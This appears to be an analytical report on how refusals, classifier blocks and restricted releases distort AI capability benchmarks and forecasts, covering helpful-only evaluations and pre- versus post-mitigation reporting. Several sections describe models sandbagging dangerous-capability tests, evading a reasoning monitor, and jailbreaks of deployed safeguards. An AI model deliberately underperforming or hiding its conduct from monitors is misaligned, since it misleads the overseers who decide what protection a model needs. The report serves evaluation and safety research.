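A tester who used the public API without fallback and scored every flagged run as zero would have measured an average of at most 0.12 steps, even if all three unflagged runs had earned full marks. The same weights could therefore appear on three leaderboards with scores of about 0.1, 5.6 and 10.75.

### What each trend line would predict

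Someone who tracks only the publicly available Claude models would put the state of the art in June 2026 at about 5.6 steps. The strongest restricted model reached 10.75, nearly twice as many. Extrapolating from the scores can widen this gap. Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by about two months, so a straight line through their scores rises by about 0.85 steps every two months.

| Series | Earlier model | June 2026 | Straight line to December 2026 |
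|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models that anyone can use | 5.56 (Opus 4.8) | about 5.56 (Fable 5) | about 5.6 |
| Restricted Claude models | 9.90 (Mythos Preview) | 10.75 (Mythos 5) | about 13.3 |

The public line is flat, so a forecaster might conclude that progress in hacking had stalled. By December the two forecasts would differ by 7.7 steps, up from 5.2 in June.

A trend based on two points is unreliable, and other evidence suggests the restricted line should be flatter. UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found that they performed about as well as Mythos Preview. Each model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Even if the restricted line is flat, the error in December is still about five steps.

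A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the pace of progress, by entering 10.75 for Fable 5 because it shares weights with Mythos 5. The public line would then jump from 5.56 to 10.75 in a single release, and another jump of that size would take it to 15.9, almost the maximum. Most of that jump had already happened out of public view, since Mythos Preview accounts for at least three-quarters of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on every test in the table.

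The public line would also jump if Anthropic relaxed the filter. If the filter let all of these tasks through, a later version of Fable with the same weights would score about five steps higher.

The error a forecaster makes by following only public models depends on the test. On CyberGym, which doesn't require a finished attack, Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.7 percentage points. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 22 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 221, though Opus 4.8 often made partial progress. The error is therefore largest on the complete attacks that worry security forecasters most, and averaging results over many hacking tests would partly hide it.

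### Anthropic published both results

Anthropic can reply that it misled nobody, because the system card gives Mythos 5's scores, states that Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly every run, and warns that results without safeguards may not be comparable with public leaderboards. A forecaster who read that chapter would have both numbers needed. The error affects people who rely on public access alone, such as an academic laboratory that tests whatever the API returns.

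The reply is sound for Mythos 5. Anthropic was right not to publish a hacking score for Fable 5, and UK AISI's tests give some independent support for the scores it did publish. However, Anthropic's launch post says Fable 5's capabilities exceed those of any model it had made generally available. That is true of most kinds of work, but someone who read only the post, and not the 319-page document, would probably have assumed it was true of hacking too.

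The reply is weaker for models that have no system card. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR, an independent evaluator, published a report on the company in November. Outsiders couldn't have tested these models or looked up their scores. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces comments in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories.

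### Which figure a forecast needs

A forecast of what someone could do with stolen weights should be based on the model's underlying ability. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own systems, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. The thief could probably also remove trained refusals with a little further training. The relevant ExploitBench score is therefore 10.75, and it could rise with better tools or more attempts. Much the same applies to employees who can run the model with its safeguards off.

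Trusted users also get something close to the underlying ability. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the groups with access to Mythos 5 as the partners in Anthropic's security program, the US government and approved biology researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to several frontier models, said that three weeks of analysis using those models matched a year of manual penetration testing, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A forecast based only on what the public can do with such models would underestimate how quickly large companies will find flaws in their software.

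Forecasts for open-weight models estimate when someone else will match the restricted model and publish the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Based on that lag, open models would have been expected to match Mythos 5's hacking ability in October 2026. A forecaster who started from Fable 5's deployed performance would have expected open models to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8 by then, and would have planned for a much smaller risk.

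The October date is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's lag is for general ability, and the lag behind restricted models could be longer. An open-weight developer might also leave hacking material out of training, and its model could then match Mythos 5 in general ability but be worse at hacking.

Near-term effects on ordinary users depend mostly on how the model performs as deployed. Most sessions never reach the fallback, so a forecast about office work should use Fable 5's own results and allow for an occasional block. Opus 4.8's score is a better guide to how much help someone without special access would get with an attack, though it may be too high.

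It is harder to say what attackers could do with the model if they try to get around its safeguards. Within a few hours, UK AISI found a way to make Fable 5 answer single questions about attacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long task reliably. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two succeeded, each on a single task, and nobody found a method that worked on most tasks. Anthropic expects its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, which implies that someone who kept trying for longer might get through.

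A misuse forecast should keep the scores with and without safeguards separate and estimate how many people can reach the higher one, because an average would hide the few attackers who get past the safeguards. If 1% of attackers got past them completely, the average ExploitBench score across all attackers would rise only from 5.56 to 5.61, yet that 1% might do most of the damage.

### Restricted models on METR's chart

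METR publishes one of the measures that forecasters use most, the *50% time horizon*. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR considers measurements in this range too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

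METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its chart as covering public models, but METR added the early Mythos Preview in May 2026, when only selected partners could use it. At the time, the chart had no result for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which were both public. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A separate list of evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but no Mythos or Fable model. A line through METR's points therefore follows neither the best public model nor the best model in existence.

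For Mythos Preview, measurement uncertainty was probably a bigger problem than the mixture of public and restricted models. Globaia, a website that charts global trends, reports that METR's horizon doubles every 129 days. The top of METR's interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, which is 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at that rate.

The same point can also make a forecast predict progress that is much too fast. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, calculates what would happen if the horizon doubled every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings would bring it to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work. With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would reach only about 270 hours in the same seven months, or about seven working weeks. The post warns that the doubling time probably wouldn't stay constant.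 Its 87-hour starting point is also well above the top of METR's interval for the early version.

Blocks could distort a time horizon even if every model on the chart were public. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Fable 5's classifiers screen for some requests in the last two. Suppose a model without a filter succeeds on 50% of 10-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. If a filter then blocks one task in five at every length, and the evaluator counts the blocks as failures, the measured success rate is four-fifths of the true rate. It therefore falls to 50% where the true rate is 62.5%, at a task length between 2 and 10 hours.

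If success follows the usual S-shaped curve, the model reaches that rate on tasks of about 5.5 hours. The measured horizon has almost halved, although the model hasn't changed. With horizons doubling every 129 days, the model would appear nearly four months less advanced than it is.

If the filter blocks the same share of tasks for every model, it pushes the whole line down but leaves the doubling time about the same. The forecaster then predicts that each milestone will arrive about four months later than it does. If developers start filtering only their newest models, the line flattens during the change and progress seems to slow. The line then returns to its old slope at a lower level, unless the developers relax their filters, which would make progress seem to accelerate suddenly. To correct for these errors, a forecaster needs the share of blocked tasks for each model.

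### Unreleased models and the pace of progress

General capability indexes also cover only models that someone has tested. Epoch AI's index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, and Globaia notes that its frontier curve shows the best of the models Epoch AI has scored. In November 2026, that was Fable 5.2, with 174 points. The curve leaves out any stronger model that remains inside a laboratory. An index entry can also include a second model's work, as the Artificial Analysis score for Fable 5 did in June.

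METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, which gave it unusual access to unreleased models. It fitted a trend to the scores of released and internal Claude models on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. According to Globaia's summary, the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

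A forecaster who had followed Anthropic's generally available models in the spring would have expected much slower growth than METR later estimated. According to Anthropic's analysis of Opus 4.7, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, the trend through the company's models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above that trend, within the margin of error. METR's later estimate adds 29 points in a year. The difference of about 15 points is nearly double the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, if the two versions of the index have similar scales.

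That difference can't all come from leaving out restricted models, because METR also had data from several more months. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reported a speedup of 1.7 times, allows a closer comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure of 1.9 times is higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. With an earlier pace of 15 points a year, 1.7 times is 25.5 points and 1.9 times is 28.5, so adding the unreleased models raised the annual forecast by about three points.

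Three points a year is a modest correction, and METR's interval includes both estimates. Adding other companies' models made more difference, lowering the speedup to 1.4 times. According to Globaia, METR interprets this in two ways. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has been catching up, but it may be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

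In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the choice of models affects the conclusion more than these averages suggest. He writes that with public models only, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration becomes visible *only* when the data include internal models. That claim is too strong, since Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of 1.7 times without the newest ones.

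METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, have not measured how much blocks and restricted releases bias capability trends. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 times comes closest to a measurement, but it shows the effect of adding a few very recent models to one company's data. It doesn't show how the trend would change if the Mythos models were missing, or if blocked answers had lowered the public models' scores. ExploitBench clearly measures the gap between a model and its filtered version, but only for one kind of hacking, where the filter flagged almost everything.

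The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this method serviceable but say it has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough and people disagree about how fast the trend should curve upwards. They added two alternative methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies and the other on those companies' revenue.

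Filters affect the two alternative measures, engineer speedup and revenue, differently. Engineers inside a company may use unreleased models with fewer restrictions, so their speedup should be closer to the underlying ability. Revenue depends on what customers can buy. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Filters might slow that growth by driving some customers away, but revenue could also keep growing while the best models stayed private. If the two measures began to diverge, one possible explanation would be a widening gap between internal and public models.

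METR's report led the project's members to forecast much faster progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Globaia reports that three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given less than a 4% chance of progress being this fast by then.

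Missing models explain only part of the revision. METR also interviewed staff and estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which matters a great deal to a forecast about AI improving itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks whether forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on the graph, and says they should have made many of these changes months earlier because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described their internal pace. He is right that there were public warnings, but forecasters had reason to wait for data that an outside group had examined. Readers of the public version of METR's report still can't redo the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

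## Testing for dangerous abilities with versions trained not to refuse

Mistaking refusals for inability is most harmful in the tests that developers use to decide how much protection a model needs. Companies set thresholds in advance, such as matching experts' scores on a biology test, and plan stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. If a model declines the dangerous questions and the evaluator marks each refusal as a failure, the model can score below the threshold. The company may then protect the model too lightly against people who get around the refusals, steal the weights or retrain the model to comply.

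OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a test on which refusals could have been mistaken for a lack of knowledge. It has 60 multiple-choice questions on knowledge people usually pick up only through laboratory work. OpenAI treats 80%, an expert baseline, as the warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% (38 correct answers), but its score rose to 90% (54) when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. The table shows all four tests OpenAI used for this threshold.

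| Test | Warning level | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The scoring rule changes the outcome only on the hands-on test. Two other scores were above their warning levels either way, so OpenAI would probably have applied the same safeguards to Astra even if it had ignored refusals. A company that relied only on the hands-on test would have concluded that the model was 17 points short of expert level.

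OpenAI describes the higher figure as a conservative upper bound, but it rises whenever the model refuses more, and a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. OpenAI attributes large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. Astra's true score on the hands-on test was still probably above 80%. It fully answered 44 questions and got 38 of them right (86%), so it would have needed only 11 of the remaining 16 to exceed 80% overall.

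Developers can replace that estimate with a measurement by testing a helpful-only version with the filters turned off, because nearly every question then produces an attempt that can be graded. The results can differ greatly from those of the release version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on getting past the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for release refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record, though with a method that would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

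### The versions behind the Mythos 5 biology results

Anthropic looks for two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic tested two versions of Mythos 5, choosing which to use based on whether the ordinary one was likely to refuse.

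| Test | Version | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help | Earlier, helpful-only | Sped up expert work, but had few new ideas |
| Uplift trials, in which people plan with the model's help | Earlier, helpful-only | Moderate to high help, but no biology plan was free of critical gaps |
| Automated CB-1 tests | Earlier, helpful-only | Reached Anthropic's benchmark on two of four scores |
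| Automated CB-2 tests | Final | Exceeded the first benchmark on both tests |
| Crop-protection exercise | Final | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |

The last two rows didn't need a helpful-only version because the tasks are harmless and the ordinary model doesn't refuse them. In the crop exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic calls this the strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. The system card later says that participants in the human-run tests "generally" used the earlier helpful-only version, which leaves some doubt about which version these teams used.

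Anthropic never directly compared the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5. It expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar". That is plausible, but the later training and the training that removed refusals could each have changed the model's abilities. OpenAI published such a comparison for Astra on three new biology tests.

| What the model predicts | Warning level | Astra | Helpful-only version |
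|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well viruses enter animal cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, and neither version reached a warning level. These results make a large gap between Anthropic's two versions less likely, although they come from another company's model. Anthropic could have checked for such a gap by running the automated CB-2 tests on its helpful-only version, since it ran them on the final model anyway.

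The missing comparison matters little for CB-1, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as having those capabilities. It matters more for CB-2, where Anthropic decided that the model fell short but said this was a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. The main evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely came up with new ideas and had poor strategic judgment. Much of that evidence came from red teaming and uplift trials, which used the earlier version. If the final model was better at either skill, some of the evidence for Anthropic's decision was out of date. The practical effect was limited, since Anthropic added new biology classifiers to Fable 5 despite its decision on CB-2.

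### The check for refusals and holding back

Anthropic also looked for refusals and deliberate underperformance in a sample of 2,440 transcripts. Of these, 1,700 came from the automated CB-1 tests on the helpful-only version, 500 from hacking tests on Mythos 5, and 240 from tests of AI research on Mythos 5. Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and separately for anything concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

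Only nine transcripts met those conditions. In one, the model harmlessly declined to game a speed test. The other eight came from the helpful-only version, about 0.5% of its 1,700 transcripts. In six of these eight, the model considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. In the other two, both from a test on DNA screening, it wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid trying too hard because the work could cause harm.

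Anthropic thinks this tendency had little effect on its conclusions, partly because the model's doubts didn't seem to lead to refusals or materially worse work. A separate audit of about 1,450 investigations supports this. It found that the helpful-only version behaved much like Mythos 5, except that it tended to acknowledge that helping with misuse was wrong and then help anyway. But of the two transcripts in which the model planned to hold back, Anthropic says only that the answers were not clearly less helpful than usual. Models also make the trade-off in this test for ordinary reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the model's reluctance made its answers worse.

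Anthropic also argues that the helpful-only version discloses the weaknesses of its work, so an expert would notice any hesitation and overcome it. This argument is a good one when applied to red teaming, in which a person reads the answer and can ask for a better one, but it is much weaker for automated tests. In one published excerpt, the model's answer included a warning that it wouldn't work against modern screening, and an automated grader would just give that answer a lower score.

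On the same test, the version produced workable designs for 2 of 10 targets, which is reassuring because Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all 10. Reluctance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but it could hide an ability on this kind of test.

Anthropic's third argument is that several of its most important tests used harmless tasks, which give the model no reason to hold back. This is its most convincing argument about CB-2. It applies to the crop exercise and the automated CB-2 tests, but not to expert red teaming, which Anthropic also lists among its strongest evidence.

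The check could have missed cases. Anthropic reports no manual review of the 2,431 transcripts below the cut-offs, so the grader's miss rate is unknown. An experiment by OpenAI suggests that it could be high if a model is trying to hide what it is doing. When OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong.

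At a detection rate of 11%, Anthropic's two cases would imply about 18 in total, or 1% of the 1,700 transcripts. This estimate is pessimistic because nobody had told Anthropic's model to hide anything. Eighteen cases would barely change the average across all the CB-1 tests, but they could matter if most of them fell on one test. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the transcripts came from the DNA-screening test. If 100 did, and all 18 cases were among them, the model would have held back in nearly a fifth of that test's transcripts.

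Anthropic is probably right that holding back had little effect. The lack of a comparison between the two versions is a larger possible source of error than the eight transcripts.

### How training a model to comply can go wrong

Training a model not to refuse doesn't always work. Researchers tested five helpful-only models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 version often refused harmful requests, and the Opus 4.5 version sometimes did. An evaluator who assumed that helpful-only versions always comply could record these refusals as missing abilities, which is the mistake such versions are meant to prevent.

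The helpful-only Opus 4.5 also sandbagged more than the ordinary model. The experiment gave each model a goal and then told it that doing well on simple arithmetic problems would interfere with that goal. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognized the situation as a test and rejected the setup. The helpful-only version more often put the goal first and gave wrong answers. Most capability tests give a model no such reason to fail, so this result doesn't mean that helpful-only scores are generally too low. But training a model to follow instructions more readily can make it more willing to underperform when its instructions give it a reason to.

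Training models not to refuse also had broader side effects. A helpful-only version of the open-weight model Qwen3 told users to commit crimes and said it wanted world domination. Several of the models agreed with users' delusions, as if the training had also taught them not to question anything. Two expressed regret when asked about harmful answers they had just given, which suggests their new willingness to help was shallow.

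Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold partly because it accepted whatever framing the user supplied and carried out plans even after spotting flaws in them. Red teamers saw this in the helpful-only version, so some of the poor judgment could be a side effect of the compliance training. If so, the ordinary model, or a better-made helpful-only version, might be more capable than the tests suggested. Anthropic doesn't discuss this possibility in its conclusions on biology. Comparing the ordinary and helpful-only versions on flawed but harmless plans would help to settle it.

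The researchers also trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Training on examples of compliance with harmful requests produced many of the same problems, while training on a similar amount of harmless data did not cause egregious misalignment. The results improved when the researchers wrote a constitution describing a consistently compliant character and trained the models on questions about it. Adding invented documents about that character made the models more consistent but also made them sandbag more, occasionally for a goal they made up when nobody had given them one.

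A developer therefore needs to test a helpful-only version before relying on its scores. The developer can count how often that version still refuses and compare its performance with the ordinary model's on harmless tasks that use the same skills. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible for a model to recognize a dangerous-capability test and do worse on purpose, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice.

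### The proposal to report scores before and after safeguards

A helpful-only score shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail. In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, proposed in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies report results from both before and after safeguards are added. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one with refusal training, filters or both. The two results together have different implications from either alone.

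| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but stronger models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe behind an API if the company protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues tested this on four models. They had no pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated ability with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, but o1 complied with less than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet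 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, and scored 55% and 45% on the chemistry questions.

Someone who saw only the refusals would group o1 with Claude and Gemini. The chemistry scores suggest that stolen weights or a successful jailbreak would be more dangerous with o1 than with the other two. The researchers chose arbitrary cut-offs of 60% for ability and 20% for compliance, so the comparison demonstrates the method and is not a safety rating.

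Their audit found that companies rarely published results from both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often they still refused, and it published no post-mitigation results. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, even though customers could fine-tune the model on any data and so remove its safeguards. Meta published one sentence about chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1 and didn't say which version it had tested. Alibaba published basic post-mitigation results for its Qwen models, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation.

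Disclosure from the three largest American developers had improved by late 2026, though unevenly.

| Developer | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both results for o1 | Both for Astra on several biology tests, and a range that allows for refusals on others |
| Anthropic | Before safeguards only | Both for Opus 5 on a test of influence campaigns; no matching scores with safeguards on the Mythos 5 biology tests |
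| Google | After safeguards only | Scores without guardrails for Gemini 4 Carbon on hacking tests |

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 comes closest to following the proposal. Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, and reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability and that the fully trained model refused. That puts Opus 5 in the safest cell of the table above for this one risk. In September, Anthropic again used a helpful-only version when it ran the same test on Mythos 5.1.

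Google's thresholds also call for measurement without safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 policy, the thresholds mark the abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional mitigations. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Google ran Carbon's external hacking evaluations "without guardrails", but doesn't say whether that meant only turning off filters or also removing trained refusals. The difference matters because Meta once used the same phrase for models that Bowen and colleagues found still refused.

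Even a long safety report can leave its results unclear. Google's report for Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor, is 217 pages long, but Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

The before-and-after comparison needs a version of the model without safeguards, but there may never have been one, because developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. Bowen and colleagues say that the developer must then make a helpful-only version for the evaluation. But that version has had extra training, so the difference between the two scores combines the effect of the safeguards with the side effects of removing them, and better reporting won't separate the two. In OpenAI's protein test, the version without refusals scored lower.

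### What outside testers receive

Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators in early 2025 mostly tested models through the public API, with safeguards on. Some evaluators now get broader access. Anthropic says it gives external evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. OpenAI has gradually widened SecureBio's access, which shows how much the type of access affects what a tester can learn.

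In April 2026, SecureBio had one week of access to versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters turned off, though the models could still refuse. This worked well for questions about laboratory knowledge, where refusal rates ranged from 0 to 4.9%. But on most tasks in a nine-part protein-design test, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining attempts.

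Some of the refusals also contained correct answers. GPT-5.5 would refuse, suggest a harmless alternative, and then name the tools or methods that the original task required. On one task, every attempt included a refusal, but the model still earned some credit. Excluding all refusals would leave that task with no score, and scoring them as zero would ignore the credit. SecureBio published both the raw accuracy and the accuracy without refusals, and recorded whether a filter or the model had caused each refusal. When evaluators count blocked tasks, they should count a refusal that contains a correct answer as a solved task.

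SecureBio also received a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and testing it revealed the ability that the release version had not shown on the DNA-screening test. SecureBio later tested the safeguards on the released model, which answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio had therefore measured both ability and safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues asked, and found a very capable model with fairly weak refusals. OpenAI had at first released the model only to selected organizations, which reduced the risk.

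SecureBio had even wider access to Astra, with a helpful-only version, an ordinary one and two configurations with safeguards. According to OpenAI, the helpful-only version scored 0.728 on a DNA-screening test, compared with 0.726 for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither version was supposed to refuse, so the tiny difference suggests this ability had barely changed between the two models. Comparing the public versions could have hidden this if one had refused more than the other.

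Evaluators need the developer's invitation to get this access, and most academic laboratories and benchmark companies don't receive one. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving government AI security institutes pre-mitigation models under strict security, so that they can independently check companies' claims. Bowen and colleagues also want companies to report both pre- and post-mitigation results to approved government bodies, even when the details are too sensitive to publish.

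When Bowen and colleagues wrote, the law offered limited support for this. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but it wouldn't have explicitly required both results. The EU's AI Act doesn't require them either, and it leaves many details to a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bowen and colleagues quote the second draft of that code, which said a company's report on a model should compare the model's assessed risk with and without safety mitigations. They warned that later drafts might drop this, so the passage is evidence of what the drafters wanted at the time, not of what companies must do now. The draft was also looser than their own proposal, because a company could compare "assessed risk" in a written judgment without publishing any scores.

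## When the ability is missing: models trained without hacking or weapons material

Testing a helpful-only version of a model can reveal an ability hidden by refusals, but not one the model never learned. Some developers now leave dangerous material out of training as a matter of policy, so their models really do lack the ability, at least in part.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed hacking material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, so it would have no way to filter requests to copies running on other people's computers. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from two stages of training but kept general programming. The stages were mid-training, in which a model reads selected text after its main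 pretraining, and reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The benchmark tests the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. A similar version that Moonshot trained without the restrictions scored 90.5%, so the restrictions lowered the score by about 9.5 points. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%.

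The unrestricted version gained 57.5 points over K3, and K3.1 Pro gained 48 of those points (83%) without the hacking material. This suggests that general skill can replace much of what the removed material would have taught. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing what is wrong, running tools and trying again after a failed attempt, all of which a model can learn from ordinary debugging.

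However, K3.1 Pro may have kept some knowledge of hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. General programming skill also rose much less than hacking did. On Moonshot's test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The hacking and programming tests have different scales, and a modest gain in skill could let a model finish many hacking tasks that K3 had nearly solved. But Moonshot's comparison measures the effect of removing hacking lessons from later training, which is probably smaller than the effect of removing everything the model had read about hacking.

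The 9.5-point drop may also understate the loss of skill. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and the unrestricted version had nearly mastered the test, so few tasks were hard enough to show a difference. Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws, though it says other advanced models are better at it, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

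### Claude Opus 5 and the lack of hacking practice

Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. This is narrower than removing all text about hacking. Opus 5's pretraining data could still have included text about exploits, but Anthropic did not deliberately train the model to write them.

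Anthropic ran the tests in the table with its safeguards turned off, so the classifiers can't have caused the differences. Mythos 5 is the point of comparison.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
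| Firefox 147: attempts with a full working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. It made at least partial progress in 87.2% of the Firefox attempts, so refusals at the start can't explain most of its failures to finish.

Anthropic withheld hacking practice from both Opus 4.8 and the newer model, yet full Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 in 250 attempts. This is good evidence that hacking skill can grow without hacking practice. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability, though newer web text about exploits could also have helped.

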